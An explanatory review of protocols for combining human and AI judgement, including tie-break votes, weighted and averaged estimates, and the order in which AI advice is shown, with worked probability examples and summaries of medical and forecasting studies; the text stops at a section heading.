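# Ways to combine human and AI judgement: from voting to working as teammates, and which decision tasks each suits

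## What a human-AI decision protocol is and how protocols differ

A human-AI decision protocol is the set of rules by which a person and an AI system, both able to form a view on the same question, reach one decision. The rules set who judges first, what each side sees of the other's view, and how the final decision is made. Some protocols keep the person and the AI apart until the end and then count votes, while others let them go back and forth without a set limit. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), a set of medical experiments, use the term broadly enough that a rule against using AI at all counts as a protocol.

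### One scan, five protocols

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system both have to read the same chest scan, which shows a small shadow on one lung. The decision is whether to call the patient back for a biopsy.

In a tie-break vote, the radiologist writes down yes or no without seeing the AI's output. If the two answers agree, that answer is final. If they differ, a second radiologist reads the scan and decides.

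In an advice protocol, one radiologist makes the decision and sees the AI's answer either from the start or after committing to a first reading.

Under delegation, a rule sends the scans on which the AI is most reliable to the AI, which decides without human review. The rest go to the radiologist, who may never learn what the AI would have answered.

In a dialogue, the radiologist asks the AI why it marked the shadow as suspicious, tells it that the patient had pneumonia in the spring, gets a revised estimate, objects again, and then decides.

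An AI teammate would start work before the radiologist asked it anything. It would fetch last year's scan, measure how much the shadow has grown, and propose another image from a different angle. Over the months, it would adjust what it flags to suit how this radiologist works.

All five could use the same AI model. They differ in how its output is used in the decision, and that alone can change which patients come back for a biopsy.

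### The basic terms

An independent judgement is an answer that one party forms without seeing the other's. The tie-break vote depends on independent judgements, but a person cannot form one when the AI's answer is shown as advice from the start.

The value of combining human and AI judgement depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each wrong on 10 scans in every 100. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on the same scan about once in 100. If their errors are correlated, because both tend to miss the same faint shadows, this may happen 8 times. On a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so no vote or rule for picking between their answers can correct the mistake. Even a rule that always picked the right answer when they disagreed would get 99 scans right with independent errors and only 92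 with correlated ones. A protocol in which they exchange reasons may correct some shared mistakes by bringing up something new, but it can also persuade the radiologist to abandon a correct answer.

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. A radiologist who improves with AI help but still makes more errors than the AI would have made unaided has not reached it. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of work on the subject, reports that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement and decision tasks, but tend to gain from working together on creating content. When teams do gain on decisions, it seems to matter that the person and the AI make different errors. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 recent works, describes an experiment in which volunteers classified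 blood vessels in video clips. Volunteers of middling skill gained most from an AI whose errors complemented their own abilities.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. How often a person agrees with the AI is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Someone who accepts 90 answers out of 100 from a system that is right 90 times may have rejected exactly the 10 wrong answers, or may have rejected 10 right ones and accepted all 10 wrong ones. Reliance also varied with self-confidence in the studies that Samu and colleagues collect, where confident people tended to reject correct advice and unconfident people tended to accept incorrect advice.

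Load is the number of judgements, the time and the mental effort that a protocol requires of people. If the radiologist and the AI disagree on 12 of 100 scans, the tie-break vote takes 112 human readings. Advice after a first reading takes 100 readings by one doctor, plus a second look at any cases where the AI's answer raises doubt. Researchers often measure mental effort with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding and frustrating a task was.

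### What separates one protocol from another

Protocols differ mainly in the order in which the human and the AI make their judgements, what they exchange, how many rounds they go through, and who makes the final decision.

The order of judging matters because a first answer can pull later ones towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. In AI-first advice, the person sees the AI's answer together with the case. In human-first advice, the person commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise. AI-first advice is also called "concurrent", "one-step" or "traditional". Human-first advice is also called "sequential", "two-step", "AI-follow" and, in the work of Cabitza and colleagues, "inhibition", because it deliberately puts friction between the person and the machine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a human-first interface that hides a language model's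 output until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the main evidence for it, and a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. The paper leaves open whether this protects accountants from bad advice or only makes them stick to a wrong first estimate.

The parties in a protocol may exchange as little as a label ("biopsy") or as much as a label with a confidence and a set of reasons. They may also exchange information without an answer. A system for gestational diabetes, for instance, sorted patients into low and high risk and left clinicians to work out the implications. In some protocols, the parties exchange nothing. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, hold that an AI output which no human encounters is not ordinarily an interaction. By that definition, the first reader in a tie-break vote never interacts with the AI.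 The vote is still a protocol, which is a reason to prefer that word to "interaction" when comparing the whole range.

Voting has no rounds of exchange, simple advice has one, and dialogue has several. In a dialogue, the designer must decide what may change from one round to the next and when to stop. One option is to let the user write these rules. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) presents an algorithm that enforces such rules over a sequence of conversations, with mathematical guarantees. It does so by restricting the AI's prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers given in place of a single answer.

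The final decision can come from the person, the AI, a third party such as a second radiologist, or a formula that averages two answers. Engineers and lawyers often describe these arrangements in terms of a loop. A human in the loop makes the decision, a human on the loop watches the AI act and can step in, and a human out of the loop does neither. Protocols that involve delegation also differ in who chooses the decision-maker. Sometimes the person hands a case to the AI, sometimes the AI assigns it, and in some designs the person can object to the assignment.

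### Levels of automation

An older tradition classifies protocols by how much of the work the machine does. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what machines do better (speed, consistency, exact recall) and what people do better (coping with variation, judgement). Most later work starts from the scale of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how operators control undersea vehicles from a distance.

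The familiar form of the scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers the full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes in time. From level 7 upward it acts on its own. It always informs the person at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

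In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced a single automation level per system with separate levels for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic. For the chest scan, the functions would be fetching last year's images, measuring the shadow, recommending a biopsy and booking it. A hospital might fully automate the fetching and measuring but leave the recommendation to the doctor. They proposed choosing the levels mainly by their effects on human performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

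The standard objection to the scale is that it describes how people and machines divide the work but hardly covers how they interact. Cummings (2014) points out in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that it deals mainly with who has the authority to make the final decision, and much less with kinds of collaboration. In the scan example, AI-first and human-first advice both sit at level 4, since the computer suggests one answer and the doctor decides, yet they differ in whether the doctor ever forms an independent judgement. The tie-break vote has no place on the scale, because the AI suggests nothing to the first reader and carries out nothing. A dialogue may pass through levels 2, 3 and 4 within a minute.

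Another criticism is that, on a single scale, any increase in automation means a loss of human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose argument Tong summarises, puts automation and human control on separate axes. A digital camera, for example, heavily automates focus and light metering but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture.

Cummings nonetheless defends the levels as a language in which engineers could discuss competing designs, and adds that nobody meant them as rigid criteria. That seems fair. The scale still works for describing who holds authority, and it is finer than newer schemes that sort work into automation, augmentation and collaboration, but it leaves out too much to be a good way of comparing protocols.

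### Which protocols researchers have studied

The best overview of the experimental work up to June 2023 is *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, a systematic review by Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2024). They searched five databases for studies from 2013 onwards, screened 3,412 papers and kept 105 in which people made complete decisions with AI help on a screen. Some papers tested more than one set-up, which gave 131 sequences of interaction, and the researchers sorted these into seven patterns.

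| Pattern | What happens | Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first advice | The person sees the case and the AI's answer together | 67 |
| Human-first advice | The person answers, sees the AI's answer and may revise | 28 |
| Help on request | The person asks for the AI's answer or for supporting information | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | The AI supplies related information without answering the question | 16 |
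| Delegation | The person or the AI keeps the decision or hands it to the other | 9 |
| User adjustments | The person corrects or changes what the AI works with or puts out | 9 |
| AI-led dialogue | The AI asks for information step by step, then gives its answer | 6 |

The counts add up to more than 131 because one sequence can contain several patterns. AI-first advice appears in about half of all sequences, and in healthcare it outnumbers human-first advice by 14 to 4. Gomez and colleagues attribute its popularity to convenience, because it is the most direct way to show what adding an AI does to a task. But the AI's influence is hard to measure in this design, since nobody knows what the person would have answered without it.

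The review includes almost no studies at either end of the range, partly because of its selection rules. Studies had to show the interface through which people interacted with the AI, so experiments that collected human answers separately and combined them with the AI's afterwards would tend to drop out. Only one study averaged independent answers. The review also excluded robots and most games, where people and machines act together continuously, so it missed much of the work on AI teammates. Its counts describe research on advice well, but they are a poor guide to how common voting or teamwork is elsewhere. They don't represent professional practice either, since more than half of the decision tasks (60 of 108) went to people without special expertise, and researchers simulated the AI in 39 of the 105 papers.

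The six dialogues look dated now because researchers had to build each one for its task. Five ran through conversational interfaces, in which users typically supplied constraints until the system could propose a solution. In the sixth, people identified birds by working through attributes such as plumage, with the AI's suggestions at each step. A large language model can hold a conversation about almost any case without such preparation, so dialogue is now easy to offer. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, attribute the wide adoption of these models partly to their human-like communication and low barrier to use. They identified 17 recurring patterns of roles for person and model in 113 papers on decisions with language models, compared with seven in the earlier review. When they tried different patterns on real clinical diagnostic cases, the choice of pattern could change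 the model's output.

The older practice of showing people the AI's advice before they make their own judgement seems to persist in medicine. Woolley and colleagues classified 15 clinical trials of AI and found this order in 13. They chose the trials for variety, so the figure doesn't estimate how common the practice is. They also found the order of judging hard to establish from trial records, so a reader often cannot tell which protocol produced a trial's result.

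### Amount of exchange and quality of decision

The five ways of reading the chest scan can be ordered by how much information the human and the AI exchange about a single case. Delegation involves the least exchange, since only one side judges. The tie-break vote reveals only that the two disagree. With advice, one side usually gives the other an answer. In dialogue, both sides give reasons, and a teammate keeps exchanging information after the case is closed.

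The evidence does not show that protocols work better the closer they come to real collaboration. Samu and colleagues report that conversational explanations raised people's trust and confidence but also made them over-rely on the AI more. In the medical experiments of Cabitza and colleagues, the tie-break vote, which they call displacement, gave the most accurate decisions on MRI scans, x-rays and endoscopy, and AI-first advice did better only on electrocardiograms. Some of the vote's advantage may come from adding a second doctor's judgement, which AI-first advice does not include.

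## Voting: combining judgements made independently

A vote combines independent judgements using a fixed rule. The AI gives no advice for anyone to evaluate. Anyone who knows how accurate the judges are and how often they are wrong on the same cases can calculate the benefit in advance.

### Why independent votes cancel errors

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if jurors vote independently, and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one of them. Suppose three radiologists are each right on 75 scans in 100. The majority is right when all three are right, which has probability 0.75³ = 0.422, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.422, for a total of 0.844. A majority of five would reach 0.896, and a majority of fifteen 0.983. The majority of three does better than one radiologist because two seldom misread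 the same scan, and when only one does, the other two outvote them. If jurors are each right less than half the time, voting makes accuracy worse. Three jurors who are each right only 45% of the time produce a majority that is right about 43% of the time.

Independence is the hard condition to meet. Judges kept apart can't influence one another, but their errors can still be correlated, since people who trained on the same textbooks tend to find the same scans difficult. If the three radiologists always erred on the same scans, their majority would be right 75% of the time, the same as each of them alone.

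The main reason to give an AI a vote is that people and AI systems tend to make different mistakes. In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) trace these differences to two sources. People and AI may have different information, as when a radiologist can question the patient but the AI has only the image. They may also process the same information differently, since a model can detect tiny variations in the data while a person can learn a task from a handful of examples. Adding a voter who errs on different cases from the other voters can improve the group's decisions more than adding a slightly more accurate one who errs on the same cases.

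### The tie-break vote, step by step

*Confirmation trees* (Andersen, Analytis and colleagues, 2023) proposed the tie-break vote as a way to use an accurate AI while a human expert still approves every decision. One person and the AI each answer a yes-or-no question, as with the chest scan, and a second person settles any disagreement.

Let h be the probability that a person is right and m the probability that the AI is right, and assume for now that all errors are independent. The final answer is right in three cases:

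- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability hm.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h(1−m)h.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1−h)mh.

The sum simplifies to h² + 2h(1−h)m. With probability h², both people would get the case right, and the AI's answer makes no difference. With probability 2h(1−h), one of them would be right and the other wrong, so the AI's answer decides the result. The tie-break vote is therefore a majority vote among the two people and the AI, in which the second person votes only if their vote can change the result.

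The same set-up gives the saving in human work. The first person judges every case, and the second judges only those on which the first person and the AI disagree, which happens with probability h(1−m) + (1−h)m.

If each person is right 75% of the time (h = 0.75) and the AI is right 80% of the time (m = 0.80), the tie-break vote has an accuracy of 0.5625 + 0.375 × 0.80 = 0.8625. The first person and the AI disagree on 35% of cases, and only those cases need a second person, so the vote uses 1.35 human judgements per case. A majority vote of three people, who call on the third only when the first two disagree, is slightly less accurate at 84.4% and uses 2.375 judgements per case.

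*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) sets out these formulas, and a few lines of algebra show when the vote is worth having.

A majority vote of two people and an AI, all judging independently, beats a single person when h² + 2h(1−h)m > h, where h is each person's accuracy and m is the AI's. Subtracting h² from both sides leaves 2h(1−h)m > h(1−h), so the condition is m > ½. An AI slightly better than a coin flip is enough, however accurate the people are (short of perfection), though the gain may be too small to justify the extra judgements.

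It beats a majority of three people when m > h, because replacing m with h in its formula gives the formula for three people.

It beats the AI alone when h² + 2h(1−h)m > m. Rearranged, this becomes h²(1−m) > m(1−h)², or

m/(1−m) < (h/(1−h))².

The condition is that the AI's odds of being right are less than the square of the person's odds. A person who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, which square to 9 to 1, so the AI must be right less than 90% of the time.

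| AI alone | Tie-break vote with people at 0.75 | Human judgements per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.788 | 1.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.863 | 1.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 1.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.919 | 1.28 |

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the vote is three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. The vote differs from the AI only when both people disagree with it. In 1,000 cases this happens about 87 times, and their votes correct 28 of the AI's errors and introduce 59 new ones.

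As the AI improves, the vote becomes more accurate but falls further behind the AI alone. Whether a hospital or a court should accept that loss of accuracy to keep a person responsible for each decision is a question of accountability, which the formula leaves out.

### Six datasets, and why the AI alone did better

Berger and colleagues tested the vote on six published datasets in which many people and an AI had answered the same questions. For every case, they combined the AI's answer with those of each possible pair of people and counted how often the result was correct. For comparison, they simulated majority votes among three people in the same way.

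| Task | Cases | People | AI | Gain over a majority of three people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, dermoscopic images | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Neural network | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Neural network | 8.5 |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 online participants | Neural network | 7.9 |
| Predicting rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 online participants | Simple statistical model using age and prior crimes | 2.3 |
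| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 online participants | Time-series model | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |

The tie-break vote was more accurate than the human majority in all six datasets, and it used between 28% (the Hybrid Forecasting Competition) and 44% (rearrest) fewer human judgements. It also beat majorities of fifteen people in every dataset. A majority of fifteen independent judges of modest skill should almost always be right, and these majorities were not, which suggests that people's errors were correlated.

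Most AI systems give a probability, which a threshold converts into a yes or a no. Moving the threshold can trade one kind of error for another. Berger and colleagues report results for the threshold that made the vote most accurate, which may overstate its accuracy. To check, they chose the threshold on four fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this a thousand times, and the differences held. A remaining weakness is that nobody actually ran the procedure. In a live vote, a second reader who saw only disputed cases would know they were disputed and might read them differently.

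However, the vote was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. This was true even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than the people and the independence formula predicted that the vote would be clearly more accurate than the AI.

Correlated errors explain the gap. Berger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as their accuracies alone would produce and 1 when they always agree. In every dataset, people agreed more than chance both with one another and with the AI. In five of the six datasets, people agreed more with each other than with the AI, and the median difference in kappa ranged from 0.09 for deepfakes to 0.70 for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In the sixth, rearrest, people agreed very slightly more with the AI than with each other, and the gain over the human majority was also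 the smallest.

To test how much shared errors matter, Berger and colleagues used a model in which the first person is a leader whom the AI and the second person sometimes copy. Copying stands in for whatever makes judges err together. In the earlier example, people have an accuracy of 0.75 and the AI 0.80. If kappa is, for illustration, 0.5 between the two people and 0.3 between a person and the AI, the accuracy of the tie-break vote drops from 0.863 to 0.793, and that of a majority of three people drops from 0.844 to 0.773. The vote still beats the human majority but no longer beats the AI, as in the six datasets. Using each dataset's measured correlations, the model predicted this pattern for all six.

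Correlation between the two people's judgements reduces the vote's accuracy the most. The vote can improve on the AI only when both people disagree with it and are right. If the second person tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, two people disagreeing with the AI may be little stronger evidence than one.

A later study, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compares the vote with AI advice on ten datasets, and its results show the correlation between people and AI. If their judgements were independent, a tie-breaker would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong about the disputed case. In fact, tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disputes in which it was right, but against it in only 47% of those in which it was wrong. The cases the AI got wrong were evidently harder for people too. The second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of cases,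 depending on the dataset, which is enough to matter for staffing.

The AI in ForecastBench is a model from June 2024, which is now well behind the best available. A stronger model would widen the vote's lead over a human majority, but it would also make it even harder for the vote to beat the AI alone.

### Weighted votes

Counting every vote equally wastes information when some voters are more accurate than others. For a yes-or-no question, it is best to weight each vote in proportion to ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the judge is right. This holds if errors are independent, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each judge is as accurate when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Under these conditions, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of the judge's answer by p/(1−p), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum.

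A person with an accuracy of 0.75 gets a weight of 1.10, an AI with an accuracy of 0.80 gets 1.39, and an AI with an accuracy of 0.95 gets 2.94. Two such people who agree have a combined weight of 2.20, so they should overrule the first AI but not the second. An AI outweighs them once its accuracy exceeds 0.90, the same threshold below which the tie-break vote could beat the AI.

Three people have a combined weight of 3.30, slightly more than an AI that is right 95% of the time, so the best rule for these four voters is to follow the AI unless all three people reject its answer. The people can vote in turn and stop as soon as one of them agrees with the AI. If the voters' errors are independent, this rule is right 95.6% of the time, about 0.6 percentage points more often than the AI alone, and takes an average of 1.36 human judgements per case. If people's errors are correlated, agreement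 among the three is weaker evidence, and this gain may vanish.

Voting can gain much more accuracy if the weights change from case to case. A radiologist who is right 60% of the time when unsure and 95% of the time when certain should get a weight of 0.41 when unsure and 2.94 when certain. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), on combining people with language models, finds that this weighting produces complementarity only if judges are more accurate when they are more confident and make different errors from one another.

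Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested the idea thoroughly in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise and asked 145 people to sort them into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images and gave a probability for every category. From some of the images, a statistical model learned how reliable each kind of judge was, how their confidence related to the truth and how strongly their scores were correlated. It then combined the judgements of pairs of judges on the remaining images.

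The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A mixed pair could therefore beat a pair of people even when the network was worse than the person, and beat a pair of networks even when the person was worse than the network. The requirement for a mixed pair to do better is looser here than the tie-break vote's m > h because the correlation is lower and confidence is used.

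But the person and the network had to be similarly accurate. Across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs did best only when the difference in accuracy fell within a narrow range, and the model predicted that some limit would remain even if people and networks made wholly independent errors. The test was also unusual, since a mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. The networks were image classifiers from 2012 to 2017.

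Confidence scores improved accuracy. On the least distorted images, a mixed pair was right 89.5% of the time when the model used only the two labels, and 93.3% when it also used both confidence scores and a correction for each side's typical confusions. On the most distorted images, the figures were 63.6% and 74.8%. The network's confidence contributed more than the person's, probably because the network scored all 16 categories and the person rated only one answer. Still, asking people how sure they are takes little effort.

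A person's label can be combined with a model's probabilities even if nobody recorded how confident the person was. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, does this using a record of how often people give each answer for each true category. Suppose a model gives a mole a 30% probability of being malignant, and a dermatologist calls it malignant. If dermatologists call 80% of malignant moles malignant, and 10% of benign ones, the label multiplies the odds of malignancy by eight, from 3:7 to 24:7. This raises the probability from 30% to 77%.

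Diagnosis from a written case description is harder to put to a vote, because there are tens of thousands of possible answers and two doctors may use different words for the same disease. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 cases from an online platform where physicians had entered 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses. They had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, produce ranked lists for the same cases, and matched every entry to a standard medical vocabulary.

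Each diagnosis then scored points from every list that named it, equal to the source's weight divided by the diagnosis's rank on that list. Suppose a physician with weight 1 lists sarcoidosis and then tuberculosis, and a model with weight 1.2 lists tuberculosis, lymphoma and sarcoidosis. Tuberculosis gets 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 points and sarcoidosis gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, so tuberculosis comes first. Zöller and colleagues set the weights from accuracy on a fifth of the cases and tested the method on the rest. Each model got its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

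Most of the models were better than the average physician, and the five together outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding a single physician still improved every model. The correct diagnosis was missing from a model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and in roughly a third of those cases an individual physician had named it, usually in first place. Adding one of the better models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

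Voting suits open questions better than yes-or-no questions. Two judges who both misdiagnose a patient can easily pick different wrong diseases, which splits the wrong votes while votes for the right disease add up. The models chose the same wrong diagnosis as each other more often than they chose the same one as a physician, so a panel of models did not fully substitute for a physician.

It is doubtful how much of this gain would remain with today's models, because the best models gained least from a physician's vote and all five are now old. The platform's editors had also chosen cases for their teaching value, so Zöller and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound on what a clinic could expect. Less detailed evidence suggests that combining people and models also helps in crowds generally. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026),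 Abels and Lenaerts found in 2025 that mixed groups of between 2 and 16 people and language models outperformed groups of either kind alone, with the models contributing accuracy and the people contributing diversity.

### Averaged estimates

When the answer is a number, such as a house price or a delivery time, the natural way to combine two independent judgements is to average them. The average can be more accurate than either judgement alone. For example, if a valuer estimates a house at 300,000, the AI estimates 340,000 and the house sells for 322,000, the average of 320,000 is only 2,000 off.

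But an equal average is often a mistake. Suppose the valuer is typically off by 20,000 and the AI by 10,000 (measured by root mean squared error), and their errors are unrelated. The equal average is typically off by about 11,200, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the valuer a weight of 0.2 and the AI 0.8 reduces the typical error to about 8,900, so a valuer half as accurate as the AI can still improve the estimate if the weight is right.

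Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, derives the best weight for squared errors. Write p and a for the person's and the AI's typical errors, and c for the average product of their errors on the same case. The person's weight should be

(a² − c) / (p² + a² − 2c),

or 0 or 1 if the formula falls outside that range. The numerator shows when a weaker judge stops being useful. Once c reaches a², the person's weight is zero. In the example this happens at a correlation of 0.5, the ratio of the AI's typical error to the person's. Put another way, the person's departures from the AI's figure must tend to go in the direction that corrects the AI's errors.

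With more than two judges, somebody has to decide whose estimates to combine first. Ferrario represents the procedure as a tree, with the judges' estimates as the leaves and an averaging step at each fork, and proves that the order need not matter. Suppose a senior and a junior valuer average their figures equally, and the result then gets a weight of 0.6 against the AI's 0.4. The final weights are 0.3 for each valuer and 0.4 for the AI. Combining the junior valuer's figure with the AI's first, in the ratio 3 to 4, and then bringing in the senior valuer's with a weight of 0.3 gives the same answer. An organisation can therefore choose the order that suits its staff, so long as it adjusts the weights and nobody changes an estimate after seeing another.

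### Limits that hold in theory

Ferrario also proves that a rule that always outputs one of the parties' own answers cannot beat an oracle that picks the better answer on each case. If the output is always the person's answer or the AI's, its error on each case is at least the smaller of their two errors, so its average error is at least the oracle's. This holds for any number of judges and any arrangement of the tree.

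A rule that picks well between the person and the AI can still pass the usual test of complementarity, which is whether the combination beats the better of the two overall. Suppose the person has an error of 0 on one case and 4 on another, and the AI has 4 and 0. Each averages 2. Picking the right party both times gives an average error of 0, which is far better than either party but only equals the oracle, the benchmark that takes the better party on each case. Ferrario accepts both benchmarks as legitimate and recommends the stricter one where a single error can be serious, as in diagnosis. Hemmer and colleagues account for both by dividing complementarity into a part that comes from following the better party on each case and a part that comes from answers better than either party's. On a yes-or-no question, a vote can achieve only the first part, because there is no third answer.

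Averaging probabilities has a similar limit. If a patient has the disease, and the doctor puts the probability at 0.7 and the AI at 0.8, no figure between the two is closer to the truth than 0.8, so no form of averaging can beat the oracle. A rule has to be able to go outside that range, as adding log-odds does. This is the same as multiplying the odds, so 7 to 3 and 4 to 1 become 28 to 3, a probability of about 0.90. The result is sound if the doctor and the AI have independent evidence, but overconfident if they have both noticed the same thing.

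In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove a result that is more troubling in practice, because it uses the modest benchmark of never doing worse than the worst judge. The judges give calibrated probabilities, meaning that the answer is yes in 80% of the cases to which a judge assigns 80%. A fixed rule for combining these probabilities into a yes or a no is guaranteed to meet that benchmark only if it in effect always follows the same judge. Majority voting, averaging and following the most confident judge all lack this guarantee.

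A constructed example shows how things can go wrong. A radiologist and an AI each assess the same 100 patients.

| | Patients | Radiologist's probability | AI's probability | Patients who need a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both suspect cancer | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Only the radiologist does | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Only the AI does | 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Neither does | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 |

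Suppose a radiologist and an AI each estimate the probability that each of 100 patients needs a biopsy, and both are calibrated. The radiologist gives a probability of 0.8 to 50 patients, of whom 40 need a biopsy, and 0.4 to the other 50, of whom 20 do. The AI's totals are the same, but the two disagree on 20 patients, none of whom needs a biopsy. Each alone makes the right decision for 70 patients. Averaging their probabilities, adding their log-odds or following whichever is more confident would lead to a biopsy for all 20 patients on whom they disagree, and the number of right decisions would fall to 60.

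The radiologist's 0.8 is accurate across all 50 patients who receive it, but not among the 10 to whom the AI gives 0.4. A calibrated judge's confidence matches how often it is right overall, but not necessarily how often it is right when the other judge disagrees. The one exception is a calibrated judge who is entirely certain, because no further information could change that judgement; a confidence of 0.95 would not be enough. Peng and colleagues give the example of line calls in tennis, where an automated system can overrule the umpire when it is certain.

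The theorem is about guarantees and does not predict that votes usually fail. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, the tie-break vote was consistently better than a person alone. Peng and colleagues explain two ways around the theorem. The first is independence, which Condorcet relied on, but nobody can ensure it between a person and an AI. The second is to learn from past cases how the two judges' answers are related. In the example, a hospital that had kept both probabilities and the eventual diagnoses would notice that patients never needed a biopsy when the judges disagreed. By ordering one only when both suspected cancer, it would make the right decision for 80 patients out of 100.

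## Advice: the person decides after seeing the AI's answer

In an advice protocol, the person making the decision sees the AI's answer and chooses how much weight to give it, without using a formula. Accuracy therefore depends on both the quality of the advice and how people respond to it. When they see the advice can affect their response.

### AI-first, human-first and on-request advice

Showing the AI's answer first takes the least effort from the person deciding. A radiologist, for example, reads the scan only once and can let the AI's answer direct their attention. This order also carries the greatest risk of anchoring, because the radiologist may never form an opinion of their own to compare with the advice.

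When the AI's advice comes after the radiologist's own answer, the radiologist has to do a full unaided reading and then reopen a case they thought they had finished. They can also anchor on their first answer, which shifts the danger from accepting wrong advice to dismissing correct advice.

On-request advice saves effort on easy cases, but a radiologist who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

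Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, measured the anchoring directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it after recording a first diagnosis. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding, and a red flag appeared when the score reached 60%. Scores of 59% and 61% are almost equally strong evidence, so a jump in diagnoses at 60% shows the influence of the flag itself. The AI-first group reported 20% of the findings that scored just under 60% and 48% of those that scored just over it, compared with 25% and 40% in the human-first group.

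The human-first group hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, which was about 5% of the diagnoses where they had disagreed with it.

Neither order was clearly better. Final accuracy was 91% for AI-first and 90% for human-first, against 94% for the AI alone. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, the AI-first group did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Both groups spent about 190 seconds on an image, but a modest difference could easily go undetected with only 19 people. Anchoring nearly disappeared for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder at those.

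When the answer is a number, researchers measure the influence of advice with the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5. That is roughly the right weight if the adviser is about as good as the person and their errors are independent. People usually move only about 30% of the way, according to earlier work collected in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026).

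In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts made such estimates for 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved accuracy on average, and experts gave its estimate nearly as much weight as their own first one. About 7% of the time, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing inaccurate advice. A time limit on half of the images didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since experts who read the same image twice don't always agree with themselves.

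AI advice can influence people even when they have to ask for it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with access to AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. This happened both when they had to request the advice and when it appeared automatically. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing to admit that they didn't know, but still less willing than people without the AI.

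### Cognitive forcing

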